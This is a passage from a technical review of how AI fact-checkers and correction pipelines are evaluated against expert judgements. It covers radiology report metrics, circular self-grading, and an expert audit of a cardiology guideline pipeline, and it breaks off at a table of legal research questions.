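In a new field, a checker can be trusted only for the error types and kind of text on which someone has compared it with experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating medical judges against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that recognises incomplete answers may be poor at spotting wrong doses. For corrections, the test should use text from the actual corrector, before and after correction, and give the checker the same sources it will have when deployed.

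Experts should label a random sample of claims that includes those the checker passed. Reviewing only the flagged claims measures the checker's precision but not its recall. The testers should also plant known errors, as they would to test human coders. By the rule of three, a checker that catches all of 60 planted dose errors could still miss up to 5% of such errors. Catching 60 errors of mixed types would be weaker evidence about dose errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they can't replace the random sample.

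Testers can then use the checker's measured error rates to interpret its results on a larger set of texts:

true error rate = (share of claims flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Suppose correction reduces the true error rate from 6.0% to 2.6%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 claims. A checker with a recall of 67% and a false alarm rate of 11% would flag 14.4% of claims before correction and 12.5% after it. The raw flag rates make a large improvement look small, but the formula recovers the true error rates.

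It does so only if the checker is equally good at judging both versions, which is unlikely if the corrector used the same checker as its verifier. The checker would probably miss most of the errors it missed the first time, which make up 15 of the 26 that remain in that example. The grader should therefore be a different model from the verifier, preferably from another developer, and its recall should be measured separately on corrected text.

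If a checker passes such a test, developers can use it to compare versions of a corrector and to choose which answers experts should read first. They need much stronger evidence to use it to approve individual answers without review, namely a low miss rate for each type of error that could harm a patient. The result applies only to the model version, prompt, search method and source edition tested, and changing any of them requires at least repeating the planted-error test.

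## Which metrics match radiologists' error counts?

To test a metric, researchers need texts in which experts have already found the errors, and radiology has the best supply. AI systems now draft reports on X-rays and scans. A chest X-ray report is short enough for a radiologist to check completely, and several teams have published radiologists' error counts for hundreds of drafts. Researchers can compare a new metric's scores with those counts.

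Most of these metrics still compare a draft with a reference report, usually one that a radiologist wrote about the same image, but they compare clinical content instead of wording. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the two texts cannot reveal a finding that both omit.

### What the radiologists counted

The most widely used dataset, ReXVal (2023), covers 50 chest X-ray examinations. Each comes with the original report as the reference and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates, using six categories:

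- a finding that is not in the reference
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier image that the reference does not mention
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier image

They also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant. On average, they found 1.64 errors per candidate, of which 1.17 were significant.

The candidates in ReXVal are real reports about other patients. They were chosen because they scored highly against the reference on one of four automatic metrics, so they are not typical of what an AI system writes. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 624 machine-written drafts, three for each of 208 reference texts, in which radiologists also counted the errors.

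Radiologists often disagree about the counts. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that two of ReXVal's radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors on the same report, which is a lot when the average report has 1.17.

### How the metrics work

**RadGraph F1** uses a language model to turn each report into a graph. The nodes are entities, such as body parts and observations, and the edges are relations between them. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes a version that averages two F1 scores, one for matching entities and one for matching relations.

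Suppose the reference reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax" (some fluid around the left lung and no air outside the lungs). It contains five entities (small, left, pleural, effusion, pneumothorax) and three relations (small modifies effusion, left modifies pleural, effusion is located at pleural). A draft with "right" instead of "left" matches four entities and two relations, so it scores (0.80 + 0.67)/2, or 0.73. A draft that reports a pneumothorax matches all three relations but only four entities, because "pneumothorax" is now labeled "present" instead of "absent". It scores 0.90, although it falsely reports a condition that can be an emergency.

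The score also depends on the version of the metric. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, one system's reports scored 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 out of 100 on three variants. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* adds that extraction errors keep even faithful reports well below the maximum. This can only apply to reworded reports, since an exact copy of the reference produces the same graph.

**RadCliQ** predicts how many errors a radiologist would count, using a weighted sum of BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a similarity score from CheXbert, a model that recognises 14 common chest findings. According to *FineRadScore* (2024), RadCliQ's developers fitted the weights to part of ReXVal and tested the metric on 40 other reports from the same dataset. The prediction is a single number, so it does not help locate the errors.

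**GREEN** uses a language model to list the errors in ReXVal's six categories and count the findings on which the two reports agree. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, using error lists that GPT-4 had written for a collection of 100,000 report pairs. The score is

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

or 0 if no findings match.

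**CRIMSON** (Baharoon, Heintz et al., 2026) weights each error by its likely consequences. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings and gives each a weight *w*: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it affects treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is minor and 0 if it is harmless or expected. The model also receives the patient's age and the reason for the examination, so calcium in the aorta gets 0 in a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

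If both reports contain a finding but the draft gets a detail wrong, such as the side or size, each detail that could affect treatment adds 0.5 to a penalty *E*. Then

credit for a matching finding = *w* × *w* / (*w* + *E*)

CRIMSON = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

A second formula compresses negative scores so that they never reach −1. If the patient has an abnormality that matters, a draft that describes a normal chest scores 0.

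**RadMatch** (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses an open language model, Gemma 4 31B, to extract the findings from each report separately, pair those about the same abnormality or organ, and grade the differences within each pair with the help of fixed rules. Because of the pairing, "moderate pulmonary edema" in one report and "no pulmonary edema" in the other count as one error, rather than as an omission and an invention. Each finding also gets one of four significance levels, and the main score is the number of errors in the top three.

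RadMatch includes normal findings, which CRIMSON leaves out. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lung, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report. RadMatch also stores every finding, pair and grade, so a radiologist can look up why it counted an error.

### Equal counts, unequal harm

Suppose a reference contains a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that can quickly become fatal), a moderate pleural effusion and a cervical rib (a usually harmless extra rib). CRIMSON's weights for these are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. Draft A omits the pneumothorax, draft B omits the effusion, and both are otherwise correct.

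| | Draft A: misses the pneumothorax | Draft B: misses the effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Significant errors | 1 | 1 |
| GREEN | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| CRIMSON | 0.75/1.75 = 0.43 | 1.25/1.75 = 0.71 |

Only CRIMSON separates a potentially fatal omission from one that matters less. RadMatch's main score would be 1 for both drafts, although its stored record would show the different significance levels.

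The weights can also produce questionable rankings. If draft C reports all three findings but puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, the credit for that finding is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the whole draft scores 0.81, which is better than draft B. Baharoon and colleagues reason that such a draft still draws the radiologist's attention to the right problem. This makes sense if a radiologist checks the image before anyone acts on the report. If nobody does, a doctor might put a drain into the wrong side of the chest, making draft C far more dangerous than draft B. A severity-weighted score therefore includes an assumption about who will read the text and what they will do with it.

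### How well the metrics agree with radiologists

The results in the table come from Corbière and colleagues, who calculated some and collected others, and from a separate test by Schwartz and colleagues. The second column gives the share of pairs of reports on the same X-ray that a metric ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The other numbers are Kendall's tau, with signs set so that higher means better agreement.

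| | ReXVal, all errors | ReXVal, same X-ray | RadEval, significant errors | Body CT, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 45.1% | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 57.5% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 50.2% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 65.3% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | – | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 73.9% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 76.9% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
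| RadMatch | 0.79 | – | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Number of words | 0.59 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | – | – | 0.40 |

The row for the number of words is a reason to be cautious about the other rows. On ReXVal, longer candidates tend to contain more errors, and word count predicts the radiologists' error counts better than RadGraph F1 does. On RadEval's drafts, word count does about as well as CRIMSON.

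### Comparing across patients and within a case

When Xu and colleagues pooled all 624 drafts, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 had no statistically significant correlation with the number of significant errors. But when they grouped the drafts by case, GREEN (0.20), BERTScore (0.16) and BLEU (0.15) had the highest correlations, though these were still weak. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.16 means that the metric ranks about 58% of pairs of drafts correctly.

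Both results can be true, because a pooled correlation mostly compares reports about different patients. The 624 drafts form 194,376 pairs, and only 624 of those pairs concern the same case. In this invented example, two patients have two drafts each:

| Patient | Draft | BLEU | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Healthy chest | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Complicated case | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |
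| Complicated case | 4 | 0.40 | 6 |

For each patient, the draft with the higher BLEU score has fewer errors, so the correlation within cases is perfect. But in all four comparisons between patients, the draft with the higher score has more errors, so the pooled tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

Pooling can also make a metric look better than it is. On ReXVal, BLEU ranked 45.1% of pairs correctly within the same X-ray and 70.7% when Schwartz and colleagues pooled the X-rays. Every other reference-based metric gained at least 7 percentage points. A short report on a healthy chest leaves little room for error and is probably easier to match, so pooling rewards a metric for separating easy cases from hard ones. The 45.1% may, however, understate BLEU's accuracy, because ReXVal includes some candidates picked for their high BLEU scores, regardless of their errors.

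The conflict in RadEval has another possible explanation. The grouped analysis dropped cases in which a metric gave drafts the same score, which left 188 of the 208 cases for BERTScore and only 89 for BLEU. According to Corbière and colleagues, the published scripts then pooled the remaining drafts, so the analysis still compared drafts from different patients. When they reran it, BERTScore's correlation was 0.06 and BLEU's was 0.12. There is therefore little evidence that these two metrics match radiologists' error counts within a case.

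Anyone evaluating corrections needs to know how well a metric compares drafts for the same case, because the original and the corrected text concern the same patient. A metric that can only separate easy cases from hard ones is useless for judging corrections. Comparing drafts within a case can also shrink the differences between good metrics. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEval fell from 0.27 to 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compared only drafts for the same case.

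### Do severity weights help?

Baharoon and colleagues divided ReXVal's candidates into four groups of 50, according to the metric that had selected them. CRIMSON's correlations with significant errors were between 0.61 and 0.71, and GREEN's were between 0.62 and 0.70, so neither was clearly better. Both did better when the researchers ignored the scoring formulas and counted the errors the language model had listed, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 for GREEN and 0.72 to 0.74 for CRIMSON. Weighting CRIMSON's errors by severity raised its correlations to between 0.77 and 0.80.

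Severity weighting probably produced this gain by reducing the influence of trivial errors, which the radiologists' count leaves out. That count gives every significant error the same weight, so the gain doesn't show that an urgent finding should count exactly twice as much as one that is merely treatable.

The same team built RadJudge, a set of 30 pass-or-fail cases in which a metric has to rank reports as three chest radiologists did. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN 10, RadCliQ 8, RadGraph F1 5 and ROUGE-L 2. But the cases closely follow CRIMSON's design. The other metrics all failed the three cases that depend on patient details such as age, which they never receive. When the radiologists considered two reports equivalent, a metric had to score them within 0.01 of each other, which is difficult for any metric that responds to wording. By the rule of three, even 30 passes out of 30 are compatible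 with a failure rate of up to 10%.

The preference test, RadPref, is better evidence for the weights because overall ratings can reflect severity. Three radiologists rated two reports for each of 100 cases from 1 to 5. The difference between the two reports' CRIMSON scores correlated with the difference in their ratings at 0.64, more than for any other metric in the study. RadMatch later also reached 0.64 with an unweighted count of all errors, so the weights may not explain CRIMSON's result. Corbière and colleagues also noticed that every pair in the published data contains one report by the medical model MedGemma and one by a GPT model. A metric could therefore improve its correlation somewhat just by distinguishing the two models' reports.

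### The hardest test: body CT

CT reports are longer than X-ray reports and contain more measurements. Corbière and colleagues built their own CT benchmark from 100 reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A language model rewrote each report three times, inserting zero to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists from a group of four then read each of the 300 versions without knowing which errors it contained.

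This test is the closest of these to correction, because each candidate is a mostly accurate text with a few wrong details. The three versions of a report also share a style and have similar lengths, so counting words doesn't help. The correlation with significant errors was only 0.10 for RadGraph F1 and 0.16 for GREEN. It was 0.35 for CRIMSON, although CRIMSON's rules were written for chest X-rays, and 0.45 for RadMatch.

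Severity weights depend on radiologists' judgements of severity, which were less reliable than their error counts. The planted errors were all meant to be significant, but of the errors the radiologists recorded, they rated only 29% as significant. Two radiologists' counts correlated at 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant errors.

Agreement between experts limits what such a test can show, but a metric can score higher than the experts' agreement with each other, as RadMatch does here (0.45 against 0.40). For a Pearson correlation, if the experts' mistakes are independent, a perfect metric could reach the square root of their agreement, which is 0.63 when agreement is 0.40. Kendall's tau doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the same reasoning applies, so a metric that matches the experts' agreement may still have room to improve.

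It is unclear how closely the experts agree on ReXVal. Ostmeier and colleagues report agreement of 0.81 in their main comparison but 0.48 to 0.64 elsewhere for the same reports. RadMatch's 0.79 is therefore either slightly below the experts' agreement or well above it, depending on the figure.

### New metrics win their developers' tests

GREEN came first in its developers' comparison with older metrics, and again in RadEval, which shares two authors with GREEN. CRIMSON came first on RadJudge and RadPref, which its developers built, and RadMatch came first on the CT benchmark, also built by the metric's own developers. Companies have a similar incentive to use metrics that favor their own models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's model the highest score on the company's own metric, while a competitor's model leads on RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ.

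The comparisons can also be uneven. Corbière and colleagues compare RadMatch's error count on ReXVal (0.79) with GREEN's score (0.63). But GREEN's error count had already reached 0.79 in 2024, so RadMatch is no better than GREEN on that dataset when their error counts are compared.

RadMatch's control experiment gave Gemma both reports in a single prompt and asked only for the number of significant errors. The correlation with radiologists' counts was 0.81 on ReXVal, 0.56 on RadEval and 0.42 on the CT benchmark, compared with 0.79, 0.52 and 0.45 for the full RadMatch procedure. Most of RadMatch's agreement with radiologists therefore comes from having a capable language model count errors.

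The extra steps produce a record that people can check. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations and confirmed that 93.6% of the errors it had counted were errors. Of the 100 errors it had rated significant, they agreed that only 75 were. The radiologists could see RadMatch's decisions, so these figures might have been lower if they had read the examinations independently.

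CRIMSON has the strongest outside evidence. It scored slightly higher on ReXVal than RadRef, a competing metric that checks a draft against the X-ray, in the paper by Schwartz and colleagues that introduced RadRef. They also had two radiologists compare 100 machine-written reports with the X-rays. CRIMSON ranked about 76% of pairs correctly by number of false findings, using either radiologist's count, compared with 52% and 59% for GREEN. For omissions, no metric agreed with the second radiologist significantly better than chance. The results for RadMatch all come from its developers.

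### Using this approach for corrections in other fields

A law firm or an airline can't simply adopt one of these metrics. GREEN's correlation was 0.63 on ReXVal's chest X-ray reports but 0.16 on CT reports, and legal briefs differ from radiology reports far more than those two kinds of report differ from each other. The method for testing metrics is easier to transfer. Blinded experts would count the errors in the original and corrected texts, and the evaluators would check how often a metric gives the better score to the version with fewer errors. They should include word count and a single-prompt error count as baselines, since a more elaborate metric is worth using only if it beats both.

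Evaluators should also report the number of errors at each level of severity alongside any weighted score, so that readers can apply their own weights. An airline may consider one wrong torque value worse than ten wrong part descriptions, and another reader may not.

On the CT benchmark, RadMatch found an average of 2.91 errors per report with GPT-4.1 and 2.18 with Gemma. If an evaluation used GPT-4.1 to count errors before correction and Gemma to count them afterward, the number of errors would appear to fall by a quarter even if the reports hadn't changed.

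A metric can also reward bad edits, such as deleting or repeating text. When Schwartz and colleagues compared empty reports with those of the AI system MAIRA-2, CRIMSON scored the empty report higher in 54.7% of cases (counting ties as half), and BERTScore did so in 90.7%. Repeating the text of ReXVal's candidate reports raised their average GREEN score by 0.08. Evaluators can run both tests on their own metric in an afternoon, by deleting all of a report's text and by pasting it twice.

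In the review of 60 examinations, RadMatch's count of significant errors differed from the radiologists' corrected count by at most one in 53 cases. But a correction often fixes only one error, and a count that can be off by one is too imprecise to determine whether that error was fixed.

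## What does an expert audit of a correction pipeline find?

Many studies of correction use one program to find the errors, guide the rewriting and grade the result, as in the main evaluation of FactCorrector. This is circular, because the text was rewritten to score well on the same program that grades it.

In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, correction reduced the true number of errors from 60 to 26. A verifier that accepted all the rewritten versions would count 90 errors before correction and none after.

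### When the detector grades the correction

Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a circular design in *GraphEval* and were open about it. A language model turns a summary into a list of relations, each linking two entities. An entailment model then estimates how likely each relation is to be a hallucination, given the source. The language model corrects every relation that scores above 50% and inserts the correction into the summary. The same entailment model then checks the corrected summary.

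By this measure, the method corrected 54% to 70% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset and the entailment model. But the detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 72% to 80% on the original summaries, so some of the statements flagged as hallucinations were correct, and some of the changes counted as corrections may have been wrong. Sansford and colleagues call these figures "believed corrected hallucinations" and recommend manual assessment. In their abstract, they omit this caution and write that the majority of hallucinations "can indeed be rectified".

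Research on search engines suggests how much circularity can inflate a score. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reordered the search results of 75 competition systems with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is. When UMBRELA also graded the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human ratings put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. The reordering did improve the results by human standards, so a circular score can exaggerate a real gain. Circular scoring also made the best systems hard to compare, with a Kendall's tau of −0.40 between UMBRELA's ranking and the human ranking among the top five. Human assessors had rated only 27 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain.

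Using a different model as the grader may not be enough. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), on machine translation, calls the problem "metric interference" and warns that a second metric may have the same faults as the first, because most metrics are trained on similar data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends human annotators as the safeguard.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three graders on the same corrections. Their verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, checked the claims in 916 answers from a benchmark in which people had marked the unsupported passages. It found 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. After rewriting, the share of answers that contained a hallucination fell by 28 percentage points when Qwen graded them, 21 points when a Llama model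 did and 1.5 points when a Gemma model did.

The gain was largest when the model that had served as verifier also judged the results, as one would expect from a circular evaluation. But Gemma had labelled 99% of the original answers as hallucinated, compared with 81% for the human annotators, so it was probably too strict to detect much improvement. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers in which the annotators had found no hallucination, and nobody checked by hand whether those edits did harm.

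### Auditing every flag

Masimov and colleagues checked by hand in their study of European cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote and rewrote the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split them into claims and verified each one. The 160 questions covered four ESC guidelines from 2021 to 2025. One hundred described a patient, drawing on 89 published cases, and 60 asked for facts such as a threshold. A practising internist, one of the study's three authors, reviewed all the questions.

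The researchers ran every question three times under each of four retrieval settings, which produced 1,920 final answers. In one setting, the search program returned whole guideline tables. In the other three, most recommendations were separate passages, and two of these also restricted the search to the relevant part of the guidelines.

| Passages searched | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision |
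|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Single recommendations from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Single recommendations from the right guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

The last setting did best, but it required knowing which section each question came from, and a doctor may not know that. With about 150 flags per setting, its six-point lead could also be due to chance.

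The audit covered all 606 flags the verifier raised in its first check of the answers. The verifier could flag the same claim in several settings and runs, so the researchers also grouped the flags into 160 distinct claims.

| Audit class | Meaning | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline text | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline text | 235 | 75 |
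| Departure from another source | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline text does not contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

An evaluator who trusted the verifier would have reported 606 hallucinations, about twice the 284 that the audit confirmed. The overcount is larger for distinct claims (160 against 59, or 2.7 times), because true hallucinations tended to receive more flags each. The verifier's overall precision rises from 47% to 53% if the standard is faithfulness to the current guideline, because version mismatches then count as errors too.

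Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 25 had a wrong numerical threshold and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Another 8 gave the wrong class or level of evidence, and 6 applied a recommendation to the wrong group of patients. The remaining 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

### What happened to the flagged claims

The table shows how the two largest classes of claims ended up after correction.

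| Outcome | True hallucinations | Verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Newly wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or settings | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The corrector repaired 38 of the 59 hallucinations and turned 15 correct claims into errors, or about two new errors for every five repairs. The rewriting step, which Vladika and colleagues had expected to dismiss false alarms, clearly did so for only 30 of the 75 correct claims in the cardiology pipeline (the 18 that were correct at the end and the 12 it left unchanged).

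Depending on the setting, the correction loop "converged" in 85% to 95% of cases, meaning that the verifier no longer flagged anything. A loop can converge because the rewriting model made a correct claim vaguer, or because the verifier missed a new error. Of the 18 claims that departed from the guideline but had support elsewhere, 11 were weakened.

Across all the final answers, 76 claims were still flagged, and 27 of them were correct. The other 49 were genuine errors:

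- 26 hallucinations that the rewriting model had failed to remove
- 17 errors that the correction itself had introduced
- 3 version mismatches
- 3 other new errors

The 17 introduced errors are 35% of the 49. The real number is probably higher, because this count leaves out new errors that the verifier accepted. Elsewhere, Masimov and colleagues mention 44 flags that led to a harmful correction.

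They conclude that the verifier limits the pipeline more than the rewriting model does. The number of errors the verifier never flagged is the better evidence for this. The 26 unresolved hallucinations don't fit the conclusion well, because the verifier found them and the rewriting model failed to fix them.

An experiment outside medicine supports the idea that false alarms cause damage. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), language models revised 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program could check. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. This fell to 70% when the models acted on feedback from a judge that was given the response but not the instruction. Revised responses met 87% of the requirements when the models were told only to revise, and 90% when they were given an exact list of the failures.

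The judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were side effects of edits meant to fix something else. On a smaller set, two more rounds of such feedback lowered the score further.

A medical verifier that has the guideline is in a much better position than this judge. Kumar and colleagues also tested question answering, where 77% of answers were correct before correction. A judge without the source lowered that share by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. With the source, one judge made no clear difference, while another, Claude Haiku 4.5, raised it by about 16 points. A verifier therefore needs the source, but having it doesn't guarantee that correction will help.

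### Would more checks catch more errors?

Masimov and colleagues report that a single run caught an average of 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. They recommend running the pipeline three times when recall matters, because each additional run costs only a few cents.

These figures do not isolate the verifier's recall, because GPT-5.4 apparently wrote a new answer for each run. The researchers describe one initial answer per question and run. An error that the verifier flagged in the first run may therefore have been absent from the other two answers. Running the verifier three times on the same answer would show how much repeated checking helps. The 59 hallucinations also include only errors that the verifier flagged at least once, so errors it always missed do not lower the measured recall.

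The researchers then gave a second verifier, GPT-5.4, the same prompt and retrieved passages. It judged all 606 flagged claims and a sample of 300 claims that the first verifier had marked "supported". The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of these 906 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505. Flagged claims made up two thirds of the 906 but only about 4% of all claims. Reweighting the results to match that share lowers kappa slightly, to about 0.48.

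The second verifier confirmed 234 of the 284 flags that marked true hallucinations, but it also confirmed 113 of the 235 flags that the audit classed as verifier errors. If the pipeline acted only on flags the second verifier confirmed, its precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but it would lose 18% of the true detections.

Some of those 113 flags may have been right. The internist re-examined the 62 distinct claims provisionally labelled as hallucinations and reclassified three. The paper describes no similar review of the claims labelled as verifier errors, so her review could lower the number of hallucinations but not raise it. If all 113 flags were right, the first verifier's precision would be 66%, so the true figure may lie between 47% and 66%.

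### Errors among the accepted claims

The internist also checked for errors that the first verifier had missed. Of the 300 claims in the sample that the first verifier had accepted, the second verifier had agreed with 289 and disputed 11. The internist reviewed 100 of the 300 without seeing either model's verdict. She found 2 errors in a random 89 of the 289 agreed claims and 3 errors in the 11 disputed claims.

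Disputed claims were far more common in her review than among accepted claims in general, so each group has to be weighted by its share of the 300:

share of accepted claims that are wrong = (289/300)(2/89) + (11/300)(3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 5% (5 out of 100). That is about 1.6 times the weighted estimate of 3.2%, although Masimov and colleagues say it would overstate the rate "roughly threefold".

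The five errors were small changes to guideline content. Two were the threshold errors described earlier (175 beats per minute instead of 170). Of the other three answers, one excluded 130 mmHg from a blood pressure target range that includes it, one changed a Class IIa recommendation to Class I, and one extended exercise advice to patients with other genotypes. The researchers estimate that a program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs with the guideline would have caught four of the five.

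The second verifier, GPT-5.4, probably refuted only about a third of the errors in the 300 claims. It refuted three of these five errors and called a fourth unverifiable, but the two errors among the 89 randomly chosen claims represent about 6.5 among the 289, so the 300 claims probably contained 9 or 10 errors. The five errors therefore don't show that a second verifier could catch most of the remaining ones. Disputed claims are still a good place for an expert to start, since 27% of them were wrong, compared with 2% of the others.

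### Do only 1.7% of final answers contain errors?

The study's main result is that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error. This figure counts only answers in which the verifier was still flagging a claim at the end, so an answer with a threshold of 175 that the verifier had accepted counts as free of errors.

The blind review allows a rough estimate of how many such answers there are. The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims, about 7.4 per answer. As an illustration, which is not a result of the study, suppose that 3.2% of these claims are wrong and that errors occur independently:

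share of answers with an undetected error = 1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 = 21%

That is roughly one answer in five, with the limits of the confidence interval giving 5% and 40%. Fewer answers would be affected if errors tend to cluster in the same answers. The estimate also assumes that the first-pass error rate still holds for the final answers. Even so, 1.7% is best read as the share of answers with a known, unresolved error.

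The result also looks better because the denominator includes all 1,920 answers, although the verifier initially flagged a claim in at most 606 of them. Among the answers that the pipeline tried to correct, at least 5% ended with a known genuine error.

Masimov and colleagues also say that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32. But 284 is the number of claims, while 32 is the number of answers. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

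Undetected errors would make the reduction much smaller. If 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, about 450 errors went undetected. Adding these to both totals gives a fall from about 740 errors to 500, or roughly a third. By the same estimate, the verifier's first check caught only 39% of all errors, though the confidence interval allows any recall between 23% and 75%.

A larger review would narrow this range. To estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, the internist would have to check about 1,200 randomly chosen claims, which would take 40 hours at two minutes per claim. Model fees for the whole study were $51.82, so expert time is the main expense in such an audit.

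A second clinician would help measure how often specialists disagree, since only one internist confirmed the hallucinations and judged the accepted claims. She also reviewed only accepted claims marked "supported", not those marked "unverifiable", which include all statements about individual patients. A stronger verifier than GPT-4.1-mini might improve both precision and recall.

### How the cancer study compares

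The earlier cancer study by Vladika and colleagues measured the harm done by correction. Medical raters checked the verdict on every claim, including accepted ones, and recorded whether each answer became better or worse. Vladika and colleagues could therefore measure recall directly, without estimating it from a small sample. Masimov and colleagues incorrectly present their own study as the first of its kind to measure this harm, and in their comparison table they incorrectly list the cancer study as not having measured it.

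The version published in September 2026 gives these results for the main pipeline, in which GPT-4o performed every step:

| Question set | Questions | Precision | Recall | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 50 | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, test set | 60 | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
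| Neurology | 65 | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The figures given earlier for this pipeline come from the 2025 preprint by Vladika and colleagues, and some of them differ from these.

Precision was higher than in the cardiology study on all four sets, but the 100% on the test set is based on very few flags, since only 7 of the 60 answers contained a flagged claim. The pipelines also differed in important ways, because the cancer pipeline gave the writing model guideline passages from the start and used a larger model as the verifier. Recall was about 50% on the three sets the researchers had not used for tuning, so a better verifier than GPT-4.1-mini may still miss about half the errors.

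False alarms did less damage in the cancer study than in the cardiology study, where 20% (15 of 75) of the correct claims that the verifier had wrongly flagged became false. In the cancer study, the rate was 17% on the tumour board cases and zero on the other sets. The rate depended strongly on the model, and when other models ran the pipeline on the tuning questions, it was 44% for MedGemma 27B and 50% for Llama 3 70B.

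The abstract's best figure, a hallucination detection rate of 80%, also comes from MedGemma on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of the hallucinations on those questions, and 38%, 25% and 0% on the other sets. These percentages are unstable because hallucinations made up at most about 2% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers.

The expert labels are uncertain too. Four physicians rated the test set and agreed unanimously in 85% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of errors. Rare errors do lower kappa, but so would poor agreement about which claims were wrong, and neither figure rules that out.

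The cancer study also used GPT-4o to grade answers on a benchmark of 20 patient cases against fixed criteria. GPT-4o's own answers gained 1.1 points from the fact-checking pipeline and 2.9 points from a simpler method in which it criticised and revised them. Because GPT-4o wrote, criticised and graded these answers, part of the larger gain may reflect its own biases. For three small open models, fact-checking produced the larger gain, although GPT-4o graded those answers too.

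## How is accuracy judged in law, aviation and medicines regulation?

The internist in the cardiology audit could settle most disputes by checking one guideline. A lawyer checking a legal answer may need to read several court opinions and find out whether a later court has overruled any of them. Aviation researchers check answers against accident reports, and medicines regulators ask for test data with known answers. Little of the evidence from these fields is about correction itself, but it shows what a corrector would have to get right.

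### Commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant companies in American legal research, sell tools that search a legal database and write an answer from the results. Both had advertised these tools as avoiding hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the tools between March and May 2024. They registered their 202 questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't choose questions based on how the tools performed.

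| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A bar exam question |
| Specific to a place or date | 70 | Must employers in one federal circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case that lets prosecutors charge a pedestrian with stealing sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

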